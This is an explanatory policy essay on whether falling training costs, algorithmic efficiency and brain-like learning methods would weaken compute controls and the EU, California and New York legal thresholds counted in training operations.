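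A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s, always with the same data, and every record is fully documented. Gundlach combined the results with earlier work on GPT-2 and found that the operations needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold a year if better use of data is included. During the contest, almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and only about 10% came from running the chips more efficiently.

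Karpathy's nanochat model provides another check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

**600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)**

Only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they cut that number 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Gundlach's figure. Byrnes thinks that, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction, the learning algorithm alone has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents these numbers as an outsider's guesses.

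How long compute controls could last depends heavily on which side is right. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that such controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 8×10^13 operations per second by the figure Byrnes uses, or 2.6×10^21 in a year at full speed. Training Grok 4 took about 190,000 times as many operations as the card performs in that year. The table shows how long the number of operations needed to match Grok 4 would take to fall to a person's lifetime total, or to what one such card can perform in a year.

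| Yearly fall in operations needed | Basis | To 6×10^23 (a person's 20 years) | To 2.6×10^21 (one gaming card for a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, learning algorithm only | 25 years | 46 years |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, small models, same data | 14 years | 26 years |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | 6 years | 11 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess, all training | 3 years | 5 years |

The years count from Grok 4's release in 2025 and assume that gaming cards don't improve. The faster rates are least reliable in the last column. If much of the measured progress comes from methods that help only in large training runs, a developer with one card won't get the same benefit. Distillation could bring the date forward, but only for someone with access to a stronger model's outputs.

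### Why cheaper answers don't mean cheaper training

The cost of running AI has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. Their study for Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter.

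The drop looks smaller across the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected more than 21,000 posted prices and found that prices for models of the same quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write many more tokens as they reason. Someone who only wants last year's results can get them very cheaply, but people who keep moving to the newest models may not see their bills fall.

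None of these figures measures what it takes to train a model. Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusts for both and finds an improvement of only about threefold a year, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of that.

Developers can also use more compute in training so that a model needs less to run. They do this by overtraining, which means training a small model on far more data than would be worthwhile if only training compute mattered. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model to a tenth this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

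Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train and will write 100 trillion replies at 10^14 operations each. The replies will take 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as training. If the developer instead uses 10^27 operations for training and cuts each reply to 10^13, the total falls from about 10^28 to 2×10^27. Users pay a tenth as much, but the training run is ten times larger, which makes it easier to detect.

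The price of a given result has fallen sharply, but the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Lower running costs weaken controls on who can use a finished model but have little bearing on controls on training.

### Byrnes's case for a brain on a gaming card

Byrnes expects the big reduction in operations to come from AI other than language models. In 2025 Byrnes argued that AI able to match a leading scientist might both learn and run on something like a single gaming GPU.

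Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, and that no amount of additional training will let them do some things people can do, such as found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without help. Since people can do these things, Byrnes reasons, some other learning algorithm must be capable of them. Byrnes calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and looks for it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, which Byrnes takes as a sign that it applies one general learning method to everything from vision to language.

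Byrnes then estimates that running such an algorithm would take at most 10^14 operations per second, and an RTX 4090 can do nearly that many.

Byrnes estimates that all the brain's synapses together store only about 10 gigabytes of information. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge that a language model also has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. A language model can store that knowledge in roughly a gigabyte, so the whole cortex would need about 10. To learn that much, a person would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate Byrnes thinks is, if anything, too high. An RTX 4090 could hold all 10 gigabytes in memory and read through them 100 times a second.

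Byrnes compares the time people spend learning with the time they spend working. It takes about 20 years to raise a competent engineer, so learning takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate that this ratio could be several hundred million. If a brain-like algorithm had a ratio closer to a person's, anyone with the hardware to run it could also train it. Byrnes guesses that training such an algorithm would take a thousandth of the operations used to train GPT-4, or about 2×10^22.

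Even on these numbers, it is optimistic to expect one gaming card to be enough for training. At 8×10^13 operations per second, an RTX 4090 would take about eight years to perform 2×10^22 operations, though lower-precision arithmetic could shorten that considerably. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would need about 11 weeks for that many operations, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost around $37,000.

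If Byrnes is right, compute controls could do very little. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and ten chips fit in a single rack. Byrnes thinks knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly. The research that might lead to the algorithm is mostly small experiments that people publish openly, and Byrnes sees no realistic way to regulate it.

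There might also be little warning. Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimportant until at most two years before it overtakes people. Byrnes suggests this might happen in 5 to 25 years but doesn't claim to know.

### Replies to Byrnes

Nobody knows how the cortex learns. Byrnes agrees, and says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, none of which has produced more than toy simulations. Neuroscientists have worked on the problem for decades, so critics see no reason to expect an answer in the next five or ten years. The algorithm also may not be simple, since some of the brain's machinery might form only as the brain develops. Byrnes replies that a simple idea can take a long time to find, as the mathematics of cause and effect did.

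A shortage of compute is probably not what keeps AI from learning with as few operations as people do. At $2 per H100-hour, the 6×10^23 operations of a person's first 20 years would cost about $600,000, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of the rated speed. Many companies and universities could afford that, but nobody has produced a human-like learner with that much compute. Low prices do let more people try, which makes a discovery somewhat more likely than when only a few laboratories could run experiments on this scale.

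Some critics think that large language models already use the brain's main methods. Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, has written that machine learning researchers have worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Cannell cites experiments in which the internal activity of language models predicted activity in the language areas of people's brains. If language models and brains work in much the same way, a brain-like algorithm may not need vastly fewer operations than today's models.

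Byrnes answers that two systems can learn similar things in very different ways. Two image-recognition networks with quite different designs will both learn to detect edges, even if one needs far more examples. His answer seems right, because the brain experiments show a resemblance in what the systems have learned, but how much computation training takes depends on how they learned it.

Other critics point to alternatives to the transformer that researchers have already tried. Several, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer for the same amount of training, but none is dramatically better. This suggests that performance depends mostly on scale and data. However, these models all learn from text in basically the same way, so they may share a limit that a different kind of learner would escape. The choice of design can also matter a great deal, since the older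 LSTM fell further behind the transformer as training runs grew.

Language models have solved open problems in mathematics since Byrnes described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for systems that learn by imitation, so at least that part of Byrnes's claim about them now looks wrong. If they keep improving, they may reach the abilities Byrnes has in mind before anyone discovers a brain-like algorithm. They might also help researchers discover such an algorithm.

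Cannell's main objection is that the brain needs its vast number of synapses to learn and think efficiently, so a machine couldn't compress them into 10 gigabytes of memory without doing far more calculation. On that view, training a human-level system would take about 1,000 GPUs, which is Cannell's figure for holding a brain-sized network. Byrnes doubts that the brain's abilities depend on storing so much. Even if Cannell is right, 1,000 H100s with their cooling and other equipment draw less than 2 megawatts, far less than the sites that satellite searches usually look for.

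Compute controls would be more effective if learning takes more computation than Byrnes assumes. The researcher davidad argues that synapses go through complex chemical changes that are too slow to affect a passing thought but could be essential for learning. Davidad estimates about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, while Byrnes assumes about one. At davidad's rate, 10^14 synapses would perform 3×10^25 operations in about ten years (3×10^8 seconds), slightly more than it took to train GPT-4. Running at 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to perform that many operations, at a site drawing around 17 megawatts.

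## Would greater efficiency shrink the largest AI projects or enlarge them?

So far, the largest AI projects have grown even as chips have become more efficient. Since 2024, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has risen about 3.3-fold a year, and the record power about 2.3-fold. Meanwhile, matching a given model takes less energy every year. If recent trends continue, by about 2030 a developer could match Grok 4 with a thousandth of the energy that xAI used. Efficiency helps both the leading developers and everyone behind them, so its effect on safety depends partly on which group is more dangerous.

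### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, look at how much performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many operations:

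**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Greater efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

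Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". One improvement in efficiency lets the large investor train such a model, a second lets the company do so, and a third lets the individual do so. By then the large investor and the company have moved on to more capable models.

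Suppose the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more operations each year, which is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023. The cost of that capability then falls about 4.5-fold a year. If Capability X costs $500 million today, a developer with $5 million could afford it in about three years, and one with $5,000 in just under eight. By the time the $5 million developer can afford it, $500 million buys the equivalent of 100 times as much training as it does now. If the developer that started with $500 million has also raised its budget 3.5-fold a year, as frontier developers have been doing, it can buy nearly 5,000 times as much training as the $5 million developer.

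Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to find new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Their basic model assumes that better methods and chips benefit everyone at the same time. In practice the leaders often benefit first, because they employ many of the researchers, keep their methods secret and in some cases design their own chips. But if Byrnes is right that cheap experiments could lead to a brain-like learning algorithm, a small group might find it and reach a new capability before any large company learns the method.

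### What the largest data centres show

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has 1.5 million. The record for power has doubled every ten months. In yearly terms:

**computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3**

**power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3**

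Dividing the yearly growth in the largest site's computing capacity by the growth in its power gives about 1.4, which matches the yearly gain in chip efficiency. This match is almost guaranteed, since a site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the operations its chips perform per joule. The growth in power is more informative, because if developers had used the more efficient chips to do the same amount of computing, the power of the largest site would have fallen by almost 30% a year instead of growing.

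The power of a site depends on how much its owner spends as well as on its chips:

**power = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar ÷ operations per joule**

A dollar buys 49% more computing each year, so spending on the largest site must have grown about 2.2-fold a year to produce 3.3-fold growth in capacity. If spending had stayed flat, the site would still have needed slightly more power each year, because operations per dollar have improved a little faster than operations per joule.

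Company accounts show similar growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Construction plans suggest the growth in power may slow. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At the recent growth rate, the record would rise from 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 to about 3,600 by then. But Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years, so a larger site could still be built by then.

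### Why energy's share of the cost matters

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), it requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy much more when the price falls. Demand for reasoning models may be elastic, because they can use extra computing to search further and check their answers, with no obvious point at which users have enough. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta, where electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because engineers found new uses for it.

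The size of the rebound for AI computing is unknown. Price elasticity is roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 from a more recent cloud study, but reports no known estimate for the matrix multiplication that AI relies on. If the price and energy use of each operation both halved, an elasticity of 1.2 would mean 2.3 times as much computing and 15% more energy use. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean 1.4 times as much computing and 29% less energy use.

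A chip that saved only energy would produce a much smaller rebound, because electricity is a small part of the price of computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for Grok 4's training cost about $31 million, or 6% of the estimated $490 million total. If a chip used a thousandth of the energy but had the same speed and price, a developer would save about 6%. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, the developer would buy only about 8% more computing, and its data centre would use about 900 times less power. If the site's power use then resumed doubling every ten months, it would return to its former level in about eight years.

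A breakthrough of this kind would therefore reduce the power used by the largest projects, but not the amount of computing they do. The reduction in power could be weakened by savings on cooling and electrical equipment, which would leave developers more money for chips. Manufacturers could also run cooler chips faster, which would lower the price of each operation as well as its energy use.

The third is that some developers are short of power rather than money. Ostrovsky reports that waits for grid connections have pushed AI companies into building their own gas-fired plants. Such a company would probably use its existing power supply to run more of the new chips, but it would run out of money long before it ran out of power. If chips were a thousand times more efficient, Colossus 2 could power about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents, which would cost $15 trillion even at $10,000 each.

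Power use has also grown so fast partly because energy is a small share of the cost, so a developer that can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity. Cheaper computing explains only part of the growth. With an elasticity of 1.2, recent price falls would have raised demand about 1.6-fold a year, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold. Much of the rest comes from AI becoming more useful. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT's weekly audience grew about 20-fold between 2023 and mid-2026, to around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

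### The same capability for a thousandth of the energy

The energy needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability can fall even while the largest projects grow. If the operations needed fall threefold a year and chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per joule, the energy falls 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take:

**ln 1000 ÷ ln 4.2 = 6.91 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 4.8 years**

Current trends would therefore save as much energy in about five years as a thousandfold hardware breakthrough would save at once, but the two routes differ in other ways. The table applies both routes to Grok 4, assuming a three-month training run.

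| | Grok 4 as trained | After 4.8 years of current trends | With chips that use a thousandth of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 310 GWh | 0.31 GWh | 0.31 GWh |
| Average power | 140 MW | 140 kW | 140 kW |
| Operations | 5×10^26 | 2.5×10^24 | 5×10^26 |
| H100-equivalents | 114,000 | 600 | 114,000 |
| Cost | $490 million | $0.4 million | $460 million |

In the gradual case, the training run needs about 200 times fewer operations, while better chips add only a fivefold improvement. The run becomes cheap enough for a small company. In the breakthrough case, the run becomes much easier to hide but costs nearly as much as before. That would help a government or rich company train a model in secret, but would do little for a small group.

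The result depends mostly on how fast the number of operations falls, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The next table shows how long a thousandfold saving in energy would take at different rates. The 12% column uses the recent slow rate of progress in 16-bit arithmetic, from Nvidia's H100 to its Rubin.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Chips gain 12% a year | Chips gain 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
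| 1.3-fold | 18 years | 12 years |
| 1.6-fold | 12 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 3 years |

Even if chips stopped improving, a thousandfold saving would take only a little over six years if the number of operations needed fell threefold each year. Chips improving by 40% a year would take more than 20 years to produce the same saving on their own.

These calculations assume that progress measured on large training runs carries over to small ones. They may overstate progress on small runs, since some methods help mainly in large ones and distillation needs a stronger model to copy.

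### When would more scale stop paying?

The leaders' extra spending keeps them ahead only while more computing makes their models noticeably better. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits. Programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves results, and anyone can match the leaders.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models could converge in a similar way. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at the same level and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The paper measures performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

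**loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7**

Effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.9-fold for the other developer. But each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the loss that remains above 1.7, so each further increase reduces the loss by less. By this formula, the gap in loss between the two developers is widest a little over three years after they start level, and then shrinks towards zero. Using an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks at about ten years.

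A shrinking gap in loss may still matter a great deal in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that this depends on how performance is measured. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, doubles that length to 138 steps. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

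One paper proves that a measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, always converges in the long run, but a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can finish, may not. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power helps only against other programs.

Both papers assume trailing developers keep benefiting from better chips and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Such models can go beyond human text, so they may not be approaching the limit the formula describes.

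Scaling could also stop because developers run out of money. If the cost of a frontier training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, training Grok 4's counterpart in 2030 would cost about $260 billion. Fogelson and colleagues therefore treat revenue as one of the most important things to watch. So far revenue has kept up, rising about tenfold a year at the fastest-growing AI company.

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing or investors. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

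### How soon others catch up

Most people get access to advanced AI by running someone else's model. Access comes quickly through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

How far open models lag behind the frontier varies by task. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

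A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. By October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

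For models small enough to run at home, the lag is somewhat longer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on standard tests.

This doesn't show that a small group could train such a model. Companies with large computing budgets trained many of the leading open models and then released them. In the earlier example, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget needed about three years to catch up in training. The public can run a similar model within months only if someone releases one or a thief steals and publishes one.

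### Is danger relative or absolute?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A policy with a frontier target deals with the most advanced models at any given time, while one with a fixed-capability target tries to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, from people who would misuse it. Cheap computing is a much bigger problem for policies with fixed-capability targets.

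If a model's danger depends mainly on how capable it is relative to other models, the leading developers matter most, even if older models become cheap. New risks, including an AI that its developer can't control, would appear first in the leaders' models. The leaders could also help defend everyone else by using their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues add that even when weaker models have nearly caught up, the leaders can run far more copies of their models. On this view, a regulator is right to focus on a few very large projects.

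If a model's danger depends mainly on its absolute capability, being ahead offers much less protection. Someone who wants to make a known pathogen needs only a good enough model, even if a better one exists. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The same problem applies to loss of control. If any model above a certain capability level is impossible to control, restraint by the leading developers only delays someone else building one.

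Some defenders have time to use their lead. When a frontier model finds a flaw, software companies can fix it, and an older model's ability to exploit it then becomes much less useful. But users also have to install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per release.

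Biology is closer to the absolute case, because nobody can update the human body the way they update software. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Governments could still learn that such an ability was coming by overseeing the largest developers. They would then have perhaps a few years to prepare if small groups had to train their own models, but only months if a developer released one.

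## Would legal thresholds counted in operations still pick out the right models?

Legal thresholds would cover the same models even if AI hardware used a thousandth of the energy, because they are based on training operations rather than energy use. But if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, those models will fall below the thresholds. The European Union can still extend its rules to a model below its threshold, while California would have to change its law to do so.

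### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a category for models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into it by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The official text of July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, keeps the 10^25 threshold.

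The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower figure, 10^23 operations. A model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than this and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document how it works, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The figure is only a guide, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is exempt, while a versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be covered.

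The Commission first proposed 10^22 for the lower threshold, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. It raised this to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from universities and non-profits, which it didn't mean to regulate. Even at 10^23, Epoch AI had already found at least 201 models over the threshold when the guidelines came out, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

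The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than that must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

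The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and revenue test. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 2023 federal order, which also used 10^26 operations, is no longer in force.

The table shows what it would take to reach each threshold in a three-month training run, assuming H100s run at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed and rent for $2 an hour.

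| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose models | 22 | $94,000 |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 2,200 | $9.4 million |
| 10^26 | California, and New York from 2027 | 22,000 | $94 million |

### Fewer joules or fewer operations

Chips that only saved energy wouldn't move any model across a threshold, but cheaper chips would put more models above it because more developers could afford training runs that large.

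Better learning methods have the opposite effect. The next table uses the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier to show how many years after Grok 4's release in 2025 a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing each threshold. The calculation starts from the 5×10^26 operations used to train Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Below 10^26 | Below 10^25 | Below 10^23 |
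|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 6 years | 15 years | 32 years |
| 1.6-fold | 3.4 years | 8 years | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |

Differences between companies can matter as much as several years of progress. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5's estimated total is almost exactly 10^26 operations, so a small error in the estimate could put it on the wrong side of California's threshold.

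Whether a cheaper equivalent of Grok 4 should be covered in 2029 depends on what the law is for. The EU defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission states that this is not a fixed level of capability. By 2029 a model like Grok 4 may be too far behind the leaders to meet that definition. California's lawmakers also aimed SB 53 at the frontier. The law says that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day become catastrophically dangerous, and that the state might then need another law.

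A single threshold can't follow both the frontier and a fixed level of capability. The EU settled on 10^25 operations in 2023, when the leading model was GPT-4, trained with about 2×10^25. To stay at half the operations used to train a leading model, the threshold would have had to rise to 2.5×10^26 by the time of Grok 4. But it would have had to fall to keep covering every model as capable as the ones it covered in 2023. If the operations needed for a given capability drop threefold a year, that threshold would be about 4×10^23 after three years, more than 600 times lower than the one that follows the frontier.

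A brain-like learning method could also make the thresholds miss the most capable models. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system might take about 2×10^22 operations. If the most capable model in the world were trained this way, its training compute would be 1/500 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/5,000 of California's threshold. It would also be below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

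### What the count includes

The rules for counting operations affect how easily a model can stay below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all computing that contributed to a model's abilities, including later fine-tuning. If they generate 100 private training examples with another model and keep the best 10, they must count the operations for all 100. They can estimate the total from the number of chips, how long the chips ran and how fast, or from the size of the model and its training data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

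But developers can leave out of their count the experiments that taught their researchers how to train more efficiently. In distillation, they must count the operations used to generate private training examples, but they can leave out the training of the larger "parent" model that made those examples good. If a copy needed 3% of its parent's training compute, as DistilBERT did, a parent trained with 10^26 operations could have a copy trained with 3×10^24, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

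### What counts as an operation

The legal definitions also cover different kinds of arithmetic. California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, counts any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this definition leaves out calculations that use only whole numbers.

This makes little difference to ordinary training runs, which use floating-point numbers even at low precision. Under the guidelines, developers should count every operation equally, whether it uses 32 bits or 4, so switching to less precise numbers saves a lot of energy without lowering the count.

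The difference could matter for a spiking network trained on an event-driven chip, which can add up pulses using integers. Those additions would count in California but not under a literal reading of the EU's definition. A European regulator could argue that the law is meant to measure all kinds of computing. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter.

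The total counted toward California's threshold would still be lower for the spiking chip than for a GPU. Analysts normally count two operations for each connection in a network, a multiplication and an addition, and a GPU performs both even when the signal is zero. If only a tenth of the units fire and each pulse needs one addition, the count falls 20-fold, so a run of 10^26 operations on GPUs would become 5×10^24. The count would rise again if the spiking network needed several time steps to do the same work. It's unclear whether routing a pulse, or checking whether a unit has reached its firing threshold, should count as an operation.

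Operations on analog machines are even harder to count, because currents flowing through resistors are neither integers nor floating-point numbers. In an array of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the digital parts of the chip handle only 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so counting only those would give about a thousandth of the total for the same calculation on a digital chip. A regulator could instead count the equivalent digital operations, but none of the three laws specifies a method.

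An earlier version of New York's law might have avoided some of this. It covered "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The amended law uses California's narrower wording.

### Do thresholds apply to neuromorphic systems?

Kashif and colleagues argue that thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware. Their strongest point is that there is no agreed way to count its work. Chipmakers have reported results in units as different as synaptic operations per second and joules per answer. NeuroBench, a set of standard tests that university and industry researchers proposed in 2023, makes the chips easier to compare, but it measures things like accuracy, speed and energy use. A regulator would still have no agreed way to convert a training run on such a chip into the operations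 the law counts.

Kashif and colleagues also point out that some neuromorphic chips keep learning while people use them. The AI Act's count is meant to cover work to improve a model before its release, although under the guidelines developers are also expected to keep monitoring their compute afterwards. Suppose a company sells a million devices and each performs 10^20 learning operations in a year. Together they perform 10^26, but if they never share what they learn, each copy has had only a tiny amount of extra training. If they do share it, the total matters much more. SB 53 covers changes that the developer makes to a model, which may not include what a device learns while a customer uses it.

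Their main example doesn't support the argument, however. IBM's NorthPole test ran a language model that IBM had already trained with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The thresholds concern how much computing went into training, and moving the finished model to another chip doesn't change that. The Commission's guidelines give a simple formula for models of this type:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

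The model in the test had about 3 billion parameters. Even if IBM had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.8×10^23 training operations, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the model would have been below the threshold on any hardware.

Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per answer on a standard test. This figure would show how much energy it takes to run a model, but a more efficient chip would lower it without making the model less dangerous. They also propose recording what share of a chip's connections has changed since the last check. An inspector could use this to tell that a system was still learning, but not what it had learned.

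For now the counting problem is mostly hypothetical, because nobody has trained a large model on neuromorphic hardware. Regulators could fix part of it in advance by adopting a broader definition, like New York's original one, and agreeing on how to convert pulses and currents into operations.

### The wider argument over thresholds

Most critics of thresholds focus on ordinary AI models. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between training compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Many small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. Better data or more time to reason before answering can improve a model without more training compute. Hooker prefers thresholds that are adjusted as models change and combined with other measures of risk. The research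 arm of the AI company Cohere, which Hooker then led, made the same case to policymakers.

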